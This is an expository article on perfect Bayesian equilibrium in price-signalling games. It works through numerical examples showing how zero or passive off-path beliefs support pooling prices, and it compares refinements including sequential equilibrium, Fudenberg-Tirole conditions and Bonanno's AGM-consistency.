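# Pooling prices held up by pessimistic beliefs: perfect Bayesian equilibrium and its refinements in dynamic pricing

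## Prices as signals: the game, the players and their beliefs

A signalling game models two parties, one of whom knows something that matters to both. The informed party moves first, and the other sees that move, draws conclusions from it and replies. Economists have used such games to study schooling, insurance, warranties, lawsuits and company finance. In the pricing version, the informed party is a seller who knows whether a product is good or bad, the move is a price, and the reply is a decision to buy or not. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) point out in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* that the price both sets the terms of the trade and gives the buyer some evidence of what the seller knows.

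If buyers take any unexpected price as proof of a bad product, a seller may keep to the expected price even when another price would otherwise earn more. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual solution concept for these games, allows buyers to hold such beliefs. Economists have long argued over whether it should.

The idea of signalling comes from Spence (1973), who asked in *Job Market Signaling* how an employer could learn a stranger's productivity. Spence's answer was that schooling can reveal it, even if the schooling teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to acquire. Early work on signalling did not use formal game theory, and different authors reached conflicting results. According to Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, researchers using formal models in the 1980s traced those conflicts to unstated differences in the game each author had in mind. The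 treatment of beliefs comes from Kreps and Wilson (1982), who proposed in *Sequential Equilibria* that an equilibrium should state what players believe about the course of the game at every point where they might have to act, including points that play never reaches.

### The order of play

The game begins when nature, the game theorist's name for chance, draws the seller's type, which is high quality (H) with probability p and low quality (L) with probability 1 − p. The seller has no control over the draw. In Kreps and Sobel's used-car example, quality depends on what was or wasn't done at the factory. Both the seller and the buyer know p, which is the buyer's prior belief that quality is high, held before seeing any price.

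The seller sees the type and chooses a pricing policy, meaning everything the seller announces at the start. A policy may be a single price or a package, such as a price for today, a price for tomorrow and a fee paid to customers who bring in friends. The buyer sees the policy but not the type, and revises the prior into a posterior, the probability of high quality given that policy. The buyer then responds, and both sides collect their payoffs.

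In a small example that later sections also use, one buyer wants one unit. The seller names one price, the buyer accepts or refuses it, and the game ends. The prior is one half.

| Type | Prior | Buyer's value | Seller's unit cost | Seller's profit if the buyer accepts price x | Buyer's gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | ½ | 10 | 2 | x − 2 | 10 − x |
| L | ½ | 4 | 0 | x | 4 − x |

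If the buyer refuses, both sides get zero. The buyer's value exceeds the cost by 8 for H and by 4 for L, so trade is worthwhile for either type and any difficulty comes from the buyer's ignorance. Kreps and Sobel call this the take-it-or-leave-it form of signalling. Ellingsen (1997), in *Price Signals Quality*, studied a similar game in which a single buyer wants exactly one unit and the seller knows the buyer's valuation.

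It is essential here that the buyer cares about the seller's type. Durvasula and Roughgarden compare this setting with a market in which each side's private value is unrelated to the other's. A price in that market may still reveal how much the seller wants to keep the item, but the buyer has no reason to care and accepts any price up to their own value. When quality affects the buyer's value, the best reply to a price depends on which sellers would have named it.

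This gives sellers a motive to impersonate one another, so a price can convince the buyer of an item's quality only if sellers of other qualities don't want to copy it. Durvasula and Roughgarden work through a case where quality is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and where buyer and seller also differ in how much they care about quality. They first try a price schedule on which prices of about 1.5 and above convince buyers that quality is 2. The schedule fails because a seller who values the item at 1 is supposed to ask 7/6, for an expected payoff of 49/48, but could ask about 3/2 and expect about 9/8, even when the item is of low quality.

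A strategy is a complete plan. The seller's strategy specifies a policy for each type, or probabilities over policies if the seller randomises. The buyer's strategy specifies a reply to every policy the seller could announce, including policies that neither type ever chooses. A buyer in the example therefore needs a reply to prices of 3, 5 and 9.50, even if every seller in the market asks 6. Those unused replies matter because a seller deciding whether to ask 6 has to compare it with what would happen at 5 or 9.50.

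Strategies are pooling if all types choose the same policy, in which case the buyer learns nothing from the price. They are separating if different types choose different policies, so that the price tells the buyer the quality exactly. Semi-separating strategies fall in between, for instance when one type randomises between copying the other and choosing a policy that reveals its type.

### Bayes' rule and the zero denominator

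Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write σ_H(x) for the probability that a high-quality seller chooses policy x, σ_L(x) for the same probability in the case of a low-quality seller, and μ(x) for the buyer's posterior after seeing x. Then

μ(x) = p·σ_H(x) / [ p·σ_H(x) + (1 − p)·σ_L(x) ]

The numerator is the chance that the seller has high quality and chooses x. The denominator is the total chance that the seller chooses x, whatever the quality.

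Take the example with its prior of one half, and suppose for the sake of the arithmetic that H always asks 9 while L asks 9 a third of the time and 4 otherwise. At a price of 9 the numerator is 1/2 and the denominator is 1/2 + 1/6, so the posterior is 3/4. At a price of 4 the numerator is zero and the denominator is 1/3, so the posterior is zero and the buyer is sure of low quality. (Whether sellers would want to behave like this is a separate matter.)

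Now suppose that both types ask 6. The formula gives (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2), which is 1/2 again: the buyer keeps the prior. The unit is then worth, on average,

½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7

to the buyer.

If the same buyer sees a price of 5, the formula becomes 0 / (0 + 0), because neither type ever asks 5 and so σ_H(5) and σ_L(5) are both zero. That expression is undefined, so the buyer cannot use it to conclude that quality is low, that it is high, or that the odds are still even. Any belief from 0 to 1 is compatible with Bayes' rule at that price.

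A policy is on path if the denominator is positive, so that the policy occurs with positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium. It is off path if the denominator is zero, so that the buyer sees it only if a seller deviates. Whether a policy is on or off path depends on the strategies, not on the rules of the game. If both types asked 5, for example, then 5 would be on path and 6 would be off path.

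After an unexpected price, the buyer could keep the prior belief that the types are equally likely. This is often a convenient assumption, but it is one among many. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, argues that the prior would be the right belief if the buyer had no other information, but the deviation may itself be information. Perhaps one type has more to gain from asking 5, or is more prone to mistakes.

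### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Under Nash's test, the oldest for an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. This is too weak for signalling games because it puts no constraint on the buyer's replies to off-path policies, since those replies never affect what the buyer actually gets. Kreps and Sobel note that a receiver could threaten to blow up the world in response to some message, and Nash equilibrium would allow the threat because the sender would then avoid the message. Similarly, in the pricing example, a Nash equilibrium can include a buyer's plan to refuse a price of 3, although the unit is worth at least 4 whatever its quality, so long as nobody asks 3.

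In games without hidden information, economists remove such threats with subgame perfection, which requires players to act optimally in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can stand alone as a game. Here, the buyer cannot tell after any price whether the seller is H or L, so no subgame begins at that point. The only subgame is the whole game, as Rasmusen shows in a similar model of market entry, so subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibrium.

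The remedy is sequential rationality, which requires each player's plan to be optimal at every point of the game, given the beliefs held there. Whatever a buyer believes about quality, accepting 3 is better than refusing it, so sequential rationality rules out the refusal. But the requirement makes sense only if the buyer has a belief at every price, on and off the equilibrium path. An equilibrium must therefore specify all these beliefs as well as the strategies, and Kreps and Wilson call the pair an assessment. Buyers form their beliefs assuming that sellers follow their equilibrium strategies, and sellers choose those strategies anticipating what buyers will believe.

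The textbook definition for signalling games puts these pieces together. An assessment is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or PBE, if

1. each type of seller chooses a policy that maximises that type's payoff, given how the buyer replies to every policy;
2. after every policy, on path or off, the buyer's reply is optimal given the buyer's belief;
3. after every on-path policy, the buyer's belief follows Bayes' rule.

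The definition puts no condition on beliefs after off-path policies, and Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) explicitly call those beliefs unrestricted in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*. Wolitzky (2024) teaches an equivalent definition in *Lecture 3*, but warns that the concept is harder to define for games in general, where several competing definitions exist.

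The modeller is free to choose the off-path beliefs, and then tests whether any player would want to depart from the proposed strategies. Rasmusen stresses that players do not choose their own beliefs, so nobody checks whether a belief benefits the player who holds it. Rasmusen adds that a silly choice may earn the modeller some scorn but is technically valid.

### Why one game can have many equilibria

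One game often has many equilibria, because the modeller can fill in off-path beliefs in different ways and different beliefs deter different deviations. Rasmusen's entry model is an example. An incumbent faces a possible entrant, who is weak or strong with equal probability and knows which. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent earns 50 by sharing the market. If it fights instead, it earns 60 against a weak entrant and 0 against a strong one. Both types of entrant prefer to enter if the incumbent will share and to stay out if it will fight.

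In one equilibrium both types enter. Entry is then on path, so Bayes' rule keeps the incumbent's belief that the entrant is strong at one half. Fighting has an expected payoff of 30, and the incumbent shares. In another equilibrium both types stay out. Entry is now off path, and Rasmusen assigns the incumbent a belief of only 10% that an entrant is strong. Fighting is then worth 54, so the incumbent would fight and both types stay out. Any belief below one sixth would have the same effect. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this 10% belief, but Rasmusen finds it hard to defend because it implies that weak firms enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones.

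Spence had already found infinitely many equilibria in a model of the job market. Workers produce either 1 or 2, and employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. Getting y units of schooling costs the more productive workers y/2 and the others y. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* units produces 2 and that anyone with less produces 1. For every y* between 1 and 2, the more productive workers get exactly y*, the others get none, and the employers' beliefs prove correct, so each y* gives an equilibrium. Within this range, a higher y* uses up more resources without sorting workers any better.

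Spence also described equilibria in which everybody gets the same schooling, and schooling therefore reveals nothing about productivity. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, so an employer who cannot tell them apart pays 1.5. If employers are certain that anyone with less schooling than y* has low productivity, they pay such a worker 1. Every worker then acquires y*, provided it is below one half, because 1.5 minus the cost of schooling is still more than 1. Since no one gets less schooling, employers never see evidence that could change their minds. Spence made this point about a related equilibrium in which nobody gets any schooling, and employers therefore never get data that could change their beliefs about educated workers.

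Prices can act as signals, just as schooling can. In *Monopoly with asymmetric quality information*, Laffont and Maskin study a monopolist who knows the quality of the good. Buyers can work out the quality exactly if the price rises strictly with it, but they learn nothing if the price is the same for every quality. They find a PBE for each possible degree of revelation, from full pooling upwards.

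Buyers and sellers can gain much more in one equilibrium than in another. In Durvasula and Roughgarden's example with qualities 1 and 2, one equilibrium delivers two thirds of the gains that buyer and seller could achieve with full information, while the worst equilibria deliver only an eighth. Economists have responded with refinements, which are extra conditions that rule out equilibria resting on implausible off-path beliefs. But buyers are also pessimistic in the equilibrium that delivers two thirds, where they take every price that no seller uses as a sign of low quality.

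## How a zero belief supports a pooling price

Under a zero belief, buyers assign zero probability to high quality after seeing any pricing policy other than the equilibrium one. A modeller can use this belief to build a pooling equilibrium in five steps.

1. Choose a policy x* for both types of seller to announce.
2. Work out the buyer's posterior after x*, which turns out to be the prior p.
3. Set the posterior to zero after every other policy.
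4. Find the buyer's best reply to x* and to each of the other policies, given those beliefs.
5. Check that neither type of seller would earn more by announcing something else.

The result in step 2 follows from Bayes' rule. Both types announce x* for certain, so σ_H(x*) and σ_L(x*) both equal 1, and

μ(x*) = p·1 / [ p·1 + (1 − p)·1 ] = p

Both types are equally likely to announce the policy, so seeing it does not change the odds. The same would be true if each type announced x* with the same probability q, because q would cancel. In step 3, the modeller can choose the belief freely because the formula gives 0/0 after every other policy.

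### The prices from 4 to 7

In the one-price example, H's unit is worth 10 to the buyer and costs 2, while L's is worth 4 and costs nothing. Suppose both types ask 6. The buyer expects a unit worth 7 and accepts, so L earns 6 and H earns 4.

At any price other than 6, the buyer is sure that the unit is worth 4 and refuses to pay more. A seller who asks 9 therefore sells nothing, and so does a seller who asks 5, even though the buyer would have paid 6. The best alternative is to ask 4, or a penny less in case the buyer refuses when indifferent. That earns L about 4 and H about 2, so both do better by staying at 6.

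The same check works for any common price x*. The buyer accepts x* if it is at most 7. L has no reason to deviate if x* is at least 4, and H has none if x* − 2 is at least 4 − 2, which is the same condition. The production cost cancels because each type sells one unit at either price. So every common price from 4 to 7 is an equilibrium.

No other common price can be an equilibrium. If both types asked 3, either could switch to 3.90, and the buyer would accept because even a bad unit is worth 4. If both asked 8, the buyer would refuse, and either type could do better by asking 3.90. At the top price of 7, the buyer gains nothing from accepting and might sometimes refuse. L stays at 7 only if the buyer accepts with a probability of at least 4/7, since otherwise L would earn more from a sure sale at 4.

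Voorneveld and Weibull (2011), in *A Scent of Lemon*, give a general formula for this range. Their seller also posts one take-it-or-leave-it price for an item of high or low quality, and the buyer gets a private, noisy impression of the quality. When the impression is pure noise, the pooling prices run from

max{ buyer's value for low quality, seller's own value for high quality }

up to the buyer's average value. With 4, 2 and 7 in the formula, the range is again 4 to 7. If a high-quality unit cost the seller 5 instead of 2, the range would start at 5, because H would rather not sell at 4.50. If it cost more than 7, no pooling price would be acceptable to both H and the buyer.

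The prior affects only the top of the range, which is 4 + 6p in the example. If nine in ten units were good, the buyer would pay up to 9.40 for an average unit, so pooling prices would run from 4 to 9.40. The bottom would stay at 4 because a buyer with a zero belief ignores how common good units are.

The unit is always sold at these prices, so pooling realises the full gains from trade, as Voorneveld and Weibull observe. Those gains average 6 in the example, and the price only divides them between the buyer and the seller. On average, each gets 3 at a price of 4, and the seller gets all 6 at a price of 7.

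Even if the buyer puts zero probability on high quality, the deviating seller in the example can still sell at 4, because a bad unit is worth something to the buyer. Leduc, Jackson and Johari (2015) build a pooling equilibrium by the same steps in *Pricing and Referrals in Diffusion on Networks*, but low quality has a negative value in their model, and consumers buy nothing after an unexpected policy. The more a bad product is worth to buyers, the better a deviating seller can do, and the narrower the range of pooling prices that the zero belief can support.

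### Why the worst belief is enough

The zero belief is one of infinitely many that the modeller could choose. Under one condition, however, testing it alone is enough to determine whether some belief supports a pooling price.

Let U_θ be what a seller of type θ (H or L) earns at the common policy x*. Let V_θ(x, m) be what that seller earns by announcing x instead, if buyers then put probability m on high quality and reply optimally, with ties broken against the seller. The condition is that V_θ(x, m) never falls as m rises, for either type and any policy x. This means a deviating seller never loses when buyers are more optimistic about quality.

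**Worst-belief lemma.** Under this condition, some off-path beliefs support pooling at x* if and only if the zero belief does.

One direction is immediate, because the zero belief is itself a possible belief. For the other, suppose that some beliefs m(x) deter both types, so that V_θ(x, m(x)) ≤ U_θ for each type and every x other than x*. Since m(x) cannot be less than zero,

V_θ(x, 0) ≤ V_θ(x, m(x)) ≤ U_θ

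and the zero belief deters both types as well. Changing the off-path beliefs has no effect on U_θ, because buyers still hold the prior after x* and still reply to it in the same way. This completes the proof.

The lemma is most useful for ruling out equilibria. If a seller gains from some deviation even when buyers hold the most pessimistic belief, no other belief can support the equilibrium.

Kreps and Sobel describe the kind of game in which this works. Receivers respond more favourably when they are more optimistic about the sender, and every type of sender prefers a more favourable response. Both conditions hold in the example. A buyer who puts probability m on high quality values the unit at 4 + 6m, so she accepts a price of 5 if m is above one sixth and refuses if it is below. Both types profit from a sale at 5, so neither is worse off when the buyer is more optimistic.

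Rasmusen uses the same extreme belief to find the most schooling that a pooling equilibrium like Spence's can sustain. Workers produce 2 or 5.5 with equal chance, and s units of schooling cost a worker of ability a 8s/a. Workers who stay in the pool are paid the average, 3.75, while under that belief those who skip school are paid 2. Low-ability workers therefore stay if 3.75 − 4s is at least 2, so s can be at most 7/16. At that level high-ability workers still earn about 3.1 after the cost of schooling, so only the low-ability workers' condition limits s. In the price example both types had the same condition because a price cut costs them the same amount, but schooling costs low-ability workers more.

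The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the seller's profit in every equilibrium, including those without pooling. Durvasula and Roughgarden prove a version of this for a market in which buyers differ in how much they care about quality. Whatever the price, a buyer's estimate of quality is an average of the estimates that different sellers might hold, so it is at least as high as the lowest of them. A seller with the worst possible news can therefore earn at least as much as if everyone knew it. In the one-price example, L earns at least 4 and H at least 2 in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

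This floor can be very low for the market as a whole. In another of Durvasula and Roughgarden's examples, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller learns only whether it is above or below a threshold t. Buyers assume that every price, used or unused, comes from a seller with bad news, even when bad news is rare. Sellers with good news keep the item because they cannot get a price they would accept. If t is 0.1, trade can happen only one time in ten, in items with an average quality of 0.05, and it achieves at most 1% of the possible gains.

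### When a good opinion hurts the seller

The lemma can fail if a good reputation can reduce the seller's profit. Suppose that, in the example, a rival firm also sees the price and copies the product if it believes the chance of high quality is at least one quarter. Being copied costs the seller 3. If both types ask 6, the buyer and the rival keep the prior of one half. The buyer accepts, the rival copies, and L earns 3 while H earns 1.

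Under the zero belief, a seller who asks 4 instead of 6 still finds a buyer, and the rival stays away. L then earns 4 and H earns 2, so both deviate and pooling at 6 is not an equilibrium. Pooling at 6 is an equilibrium if, after every other price, the buyer and the rival believe the chance of high quality is exactly one quarter. After a deviation, the buyer then pays at most 5.50 and the rival copies, so L earns at most 2.50 and H at most 0.50, less than each earns at 6.

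The most damaging belief in this case is one quarter, which is just high enough to attract the rival but too low to make the buyer pay much. A modeller who tested only the zero belief would wrongly conclude that pooling at a price of 6 is impossible.

The types may also disagree about which belief is worst. Suppose that, at some price, L gains from deviating if buyers put the chance of high quality above 20%, and H gains if they put it below 60%. Buyers hold only one belief after seeing that price, so they can deter either type but not both.

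The zero belief can support a pooling price even when the condition fails. One example is the earlier version without a rival in which a high-quality unit costs the seller 5. If H asks 4.50, a buyer who believes the chance of high quality is at least one in twelve accepts, and H loses 0.50. A more pessimistic buyer refuses, and H loses nothing. The buyer's optimism therefore hurts H at this price. But the zero belief still supports every pooling price from 5 to 7, because H earns at least zero at each of them and has no reason to ask 4.50.

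### Passive beliefs leave only the price of 7

Under passive beliefs, buyers keep the prior after a deviation, so a buyer in the example values the unit at 7 whatever the seller asks. If both types are supposed to ask 6, either can ask 6.90 and still sell, so 6 is no longer an equilibrium price. The same argument rules out every common price below 7. If the buyer always accepts 7, neither type can do better than asking 7, because the buyer would refuse anything higher.

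Suppose buyers put the same probability m on high quality after every deviation, where m is 0 under the zero belief and equals the prior under passive beliefs. A deviating seller can charge up to 4 + 6m, so the pooling price must be at least that high.

| Belief m after a deviation | Highest price a deviating seller can get | Pooling prices that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero belief) | 4 | 4 to 7 |
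| ¼ | 5.50 | 5.50 to 7 |
| ½ (passive beliefs) | 7 | 7 only |
| ¾ | 8.50 | none |

The lemma implies that the lower end of the range rises as buyers become more optimistic about a seller who deviates. Pooling is impossible once they are more optimistic about that seller than about one who follows the equilibrium.

The choice of belief also determines who gets the gains from trade. Only pessimistic beliefs can support the low prices that benefit buyers, and under passive beliefs the buyer gets none of the gains.

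In Rasmusen's schooling models, by contrast, the extra equilibria that pessimistic beliefs allow are wasteful. With passive beliefs, employers would pay everyone the average wage, and nobody would go to school.

One argument for passive beliefs is that a deviation may be a mistake. Rasmusen notes that if both types are equally prone to mistakes, an unexpected move should leave the odds unchanged. *Contesting fake news* (2025) argues instead that consumers in its model know equilibrium prices carry no information about quality, so they ignore attempts at manipulation and keep their priors. This second argument would apply to any pooling equilibrium, but it is weaker than the first because a deviation may be informative even if the equilibrium price is not.

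Passive beliefs do not always break up a pool. In Rasmusen's example of a doctoral programme, 90% of possible applicants would hate economics. The university loses 10 by admitting one of them and gains 20 by admitting anyone else. If it keeps this prior after an unexpected application, it expects to lose 7 by admitting the applicant, so it refuses, and nobody applies.

The price of 7 also fails if the buyer gets a slightly informative impression of quality, a case Voorneveld and Weibull study with normally distributed errors. A buyer who was exactly indifferent at 7 now accepts after a good impression and refuses after a bad one. As the information in the impression shrinks toward zero, the buyer accepts about half the time. L would then earn about 3.50 at a price of 7, less than the 4 available from a sure sale, so no off-path belief can support 7. Any given price from 4 up to but not including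 7 can still be supported if the impression is noisy enough.

### Why buyers carry out the threat

When both types are supposed to ask 6 and a seller asks 5, the buyer refuses because he expects the unit to be worth only 4. Accepting would mean an expected loss of 1, so he gives up nothing by refusing. The model includes no agreement among buyers to punish a seller who deviates, though Kreps and Sobel's description of a receiver who "threatens with beliefs" and Wolitzky's phrase "belief threats" can suggest one.

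A seller who deviates therefore needs to worry only about replies that would be sensible under some belief, and no belief makes it sensible to refuse a price of 3.

Buyers in the price example do better when pessimistic beliefs keep the price at 4 than when passive beliefs raise it to 7. But players do not choose their beliefs, so buyers cannot adopt pessimism as a bargaining tactic. Suppose the expected price is 4 and a seller asks 5. A buyer who pretended to think the worst but privately still gave even odds would expect the unit to be worth 7 and accept.

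## What the definitions of equilibrium require of beliefs after a deviation

A buyer who refuses a price of 5 must think the unit is very likely bad, so the pooling prices from 4 to 7 depend on whether the definition of equilibrium allows that belief. The textbook definition allows it. Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions, mostly for longer games, but the main ones all permit the zero belief when the seller knows the quality. They differ on what buyers may infer from a seller who knows less and on whether all buyers must draw the same conclusion.

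### Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Game theorists call the textbook definition weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium when they apply it to games in general. It is the most permissive concept in the family. It places no restrictions on off-path beliefs, so it allows the zero belief.

The same freedom produces strange beliefs when the seller is not fully informed. In the one-price example, suppose that chance still decides the quality but the seller never learns it. Under weak PBE, a buyer who expects a price of 6 and sees 5 may conclude that the unit is bad, even though the seller chose 5 without knowing the quality and the price therefore carries no information about it.

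Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, finds the same problem in models where one player chooses a test and another acts on the result. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither player sees it. Player 1 picks the test. Player 2 sees the test and its result, then either acts or does nothing. Player 2 gains 1 from acting in state 1 and loses 2 from acting in state 0. Player 1 always wants player 2 to act.

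Player 1's best test always reports 1 in state 1, and also reports 1 half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, state 1 is twice as likely as state 0, which is just enough for player 2 to act. But in one weak PBE player 1 chooses a perfectly accurate test instead, because player 2 would take a report of 1 from the other test as proof that the state is 0. Player 2 would then be treating the choice of test as evidence about the state, which player 1 has never observed.

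Weak PBE does not even guarantee subgame perfection. Suppose one player moves in a part of the game nobody expects to reach, and a second replies without seeing the move. Under weak PBE, the second player can be certain that the first made a move that the first player's strategy rules out.

### Players cannot signal what they do not know

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, gave PBE a precise meaning for games in which chance draws each player's type independently and everyone then sees every action. As Watson summarises their definition, it puts three conditions on beliefs:

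- beliefs about a player's type may respond to that player's latest action, but not to what others did at the same time;
- Bayes' rule applies from each stage to the next wherever it can, even after a deviation;
- beliefs about different players' types remain independent.

If two sellers post prices at the same time and one unexpectedly asks 5, buyers can conclude that this seller's product is bad, but that price cannot change what they believe about the other seller's product.

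Economists call the idea behind this restriction "no signalling what you don't know". A seller who knows the quality can signal it, so the buyer may still assign zero probability to high quality after an unexpected price. But if the seller is less informed, the restriction changes which prices can be equilibria. Suppose the seller sees only the result of a test that is right three times out of four. With a prior of one half, the probability of high quality is one in four after a bad result and three in four after a good one. After an unexpected price, the buyer can at worst believe that the result was bad. The buyer will then still pay up to 5.50, so no pooling price below 5.50 can be an equilibrium.

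| What the seller knows | Lowest belief the buyer can hold after a deviation | Prices both kinds of seller can share |
|---|---|---|
| The quality | 0 | 4 to 7 |
| A test result that is right ¾ of the time | ¼ | 5.50 to 7 |
| Only the prior | ½ | 7 only |

Under weak PBE the range is 4 to 7 in all three rows, provided chance determines the quality at the start of the game. If the modeller redrew the game tree so that chance determined the quality only after the buyer replied, weak PBE would give the same ranges as the table, because players must use the actual probabilities of future chance moves. Watson discusses this approach but rejects it because it does not work in every game and because predictions should not depend on which of two equivalent game trees the modeller picks.

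### Beliefs that come from mistakes

Kreps and Wilson went further and asked where beliefs after a deviation could come from. In their sequential equilibrium, players explain an unexpected move as a mistake, or tremble. To test a set of beliefs, the modeller replaces the equilibrium strategies with similar ones that give every action some positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies everywhere. The modeller then shrinks the probabilities of mistakes towards zero, bringing the strategies back towards the equilibrium. The beliefs are consistent if some sequence of such strategies produces them in the limit. A sequential equilibrium combines consistent beliefs with sequential rationality.

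Suppose the seller can choose from a finite list of prices, with both types asking x* in equilibrium and n other prices available. Let L ask each of the other prices by mistake with probability e, and let H do so with probability e². After an unexpected price x, the buyer's posterior is

μ(x) = p·e² / [ p·e² + (1 − p)·e ] = p·e / (p·e + 1 − p)

As e shrinks, the numerator goes to zero and the denominator goes to 1 − p, so the posterior goes to zero. After the expected price,

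μ(x*) = p(1 − n·e²) / [ p(1 − n·e²) + (1 − p)(1 − n·e) ]

which goes to p. Both limits are exactly the beliefs in the pooling equilibrium, so the zero belief is consistent. Mistakes become rare for both types, but they become rare much faster for H, and an unexpected price therefore points ever more strongly to L.

A high prior slows this process without stopping it:

| L's chance of each mistake, e | Posterior if p = 0.5 | Posterior if p = 0.9 |
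|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Other trembles produce other beliefs. If H makes each mistake with probability k·e instead of e², the posterior is p·k / (p·k + 1 − p) however small e becomes. Setting k to 1 gives passive beliefs. With a prior of one half, setting k to one third gives a belief of one quarter, and letting H make mistakes with probability e and L with probability e² gives a belief of one in the limit. The modeller can also choose different trembles for different prices, so consistency excludes no belief in this game, and sequential equilibrium permits exactly what weak PBE permits. *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability* can therefore define a sequential equilibrium of a signalling game without mentioning trembles, using only best replies and Bayes' rule where it applies.

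Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Manea (2010) covers in *14.126 Game Theory*, requires replies to be optimal even while mistakes are still possible. In the example with p at one half, a buyer who sees a price of 5 prefers to refuse it once e is below 0.2, because the unit is then worth less than 5 on average. Mistakes must be much rarer for the buyer to refuse a price of 4.01, but with a finite list of prices some e is small enough for all of them, so pooling at 6 passes this test too.

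Rasmusen objects that the result depends on which trembles the modeller chooses, and that it is hard to say why one mistake should be more likely than another. The derivation supports this objection, since it shows only that the definition allows good sellers to make fewer pricing mistakes than bad ones and gives no reason why they should.

Several other definitions permit every belief that sequential equilibrium permits. Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, rank most of the concepts between weak PBE and sequential equilibrium by strictness, and Watson ranks a further group. Sequential equilibrium is the strictest concept in both rankings.

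### Infinitely many prices

Kreps and Wilson defined sequential equilibrium only for finite games. If prices from 0 to 10 must be in whole pennies, there are 1,001 of them and the tremble argument applies unchanged. But if the seller can name any number in that range, the argument fails at its first step, because no strategy gives every price a positive probability. At most ten prices can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a probability of a hundredth or more, and so on. All the prices with positive probability can therefore be listed, but no list contains every number between 0 and 10.

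Solving a game with prices in whole pennies and then making the price unit smaller can give badly wrong results, as Myerson and Reny (2020) show in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*. In their example, chance draws 1 with probability one quarter and 2 otherwise. Player 1 picks a number x between 0 and 1 without seeing the draw. Player 2 sees x if the draw was 1 and x² if it was 2, and tries to guess the draw. Player 1 wins if the guess is 1.

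Suppose player 1 must choose from a finite list. Player 1 can pick the largest number on the list below 1, which is not the square of anything on the list. If player 2 sees that number, the draw must have been 1, so player 1 wins at least a quarter of the time. In the infinite game, player 1 could switch to the square root of that number. Player 2 would then see the original number when the draw was 2 and wrongly guess 1. Player 1 would win at least three quarters of the time, so the finite equilibrium is not close to an equilibrium of the infinite game. In any equilibrium of the infinite game, player 1 never wins.

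The pricing game does not have this problem, since the buyer sees the price itself. The tremble argument also works there if no single set of mistakes has to cover every price. Myerson and Reny require only that each action eventually gets positive probability as the mistakes shrink. For any finite list of unexpected prices, suppose L makes a mistake with total probability e, spread evenly over the list, and H does so with total probability e². The posterior probability of H at each listed price is again p·e / (p·e + 1 − p). As the list grows and e shrinks, the list eventually includes any given price, and the posterior there goes to zero.

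Most economists who work with continuous prices use some form of PBE, which needs no trembles, but they then have to specify which form.

### Why "Bayes' rule wherever possible" is ambiguous

Authors often describe PBE as sequential rationality plus Bayes' rule wherever possible. That phrase is clear enough in a game with one price and one reply. In a longer game, it usually means that beliefs can be anything immediately after a deviation but must follow Bayes' rule from then on. Suppose buyers put the chance of high quality at one quarter after an unexpected first price, and both types would then ask the same second price. Under this reading, the belief should stay at one quarter after buyers see the second price, whereas weak PBE would let it jump to nine tenths.

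This reading does not cover every case. Merotto and Wolitzky describe a game in which players C and D move only if A or B has deviated. C sees who deviated and tosses a fair coin. D sees the coin but not who deviated. Suppose D believes that A deviated if the coin lands heads and that B deviated if it lands tails. These beliefs seem to violate Bayes' rule, because the coin has nothing to do with who deviated. But C already knows who deviated and has no uncertainty to update, and neither of D's two positions comes before the other. A rule that only links beliefs at one position to beliefs at a later one therefore does not restrict what D believes. One published definition, George Mailath's "almost PBE", permits D's beliefs for this reason.

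Many applied papers do not specify what their equilibrium requires of beliefs after a deviation. Watson looked at ten articles, published in 2022 and 2023 in the five leading general economics journals, in which a player sends or designs information. One did not formally define the PBE it used, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game. Because authors define PBE with different conditions, Manea recommends that students use sequential equilibrium instead.

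### Ranking histories by plausibility

In *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, Bonanno (2010) looks for a definition between weak PBE and sequential equilibrium. Bonanno considers weak PBE too weak, and Fudenberg and Tirole's definition covers too few games. The tremble condition in sequential equilibrium is hard to check, and Kreps and Wilson admitted that it was not completely intuitive.

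Bonanno's alternative ranks histories, or sequences of moves, by plausibility. Adding an action that a player's strategy gives positive probability leaves a history as plausible as before, and adding any other action makes it less plausible. A player whose turn it is to move gives positive probability to all of the most plausible histories that fit what the player has observed, and to no others. The probabilities of equally plausible histories must follow Bayes' rule. The initials AGM in the title stand for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose theory in logic describes how to revise beliefs after learning something that contradicts them.

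One of Bonanno's games shows how this differs from weak PBE. Player 1 can stop the game, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and the others nothing, or choose a or b. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 then chooses f or g, knowing only that player 1 did not stop. The payoffs, in the order of the players, are:

| Moves so far | Player 3 chooses f | Player 3 chooses g |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
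| b, then d | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| b, then e | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose player 1 stops, player 2 would choose d, and player 3 would choose f. Player 3's plan makes sense only if, when asked to move, player 3 believes there is at least an even chance that player 2 chose e. Weak PBE permits that belief because player 3 never expects to move. The strategies are also subgame perfect, since the game has no proper subgames. But player 2's strategy is to choose d, so "b, then d" is more plausible than "b, then e", and Bonanno's definition requires player 3 to give "b, then e" no weight. Player 3 would then choose g, and player 1 would do better by choosing a, which gives everyone 2.

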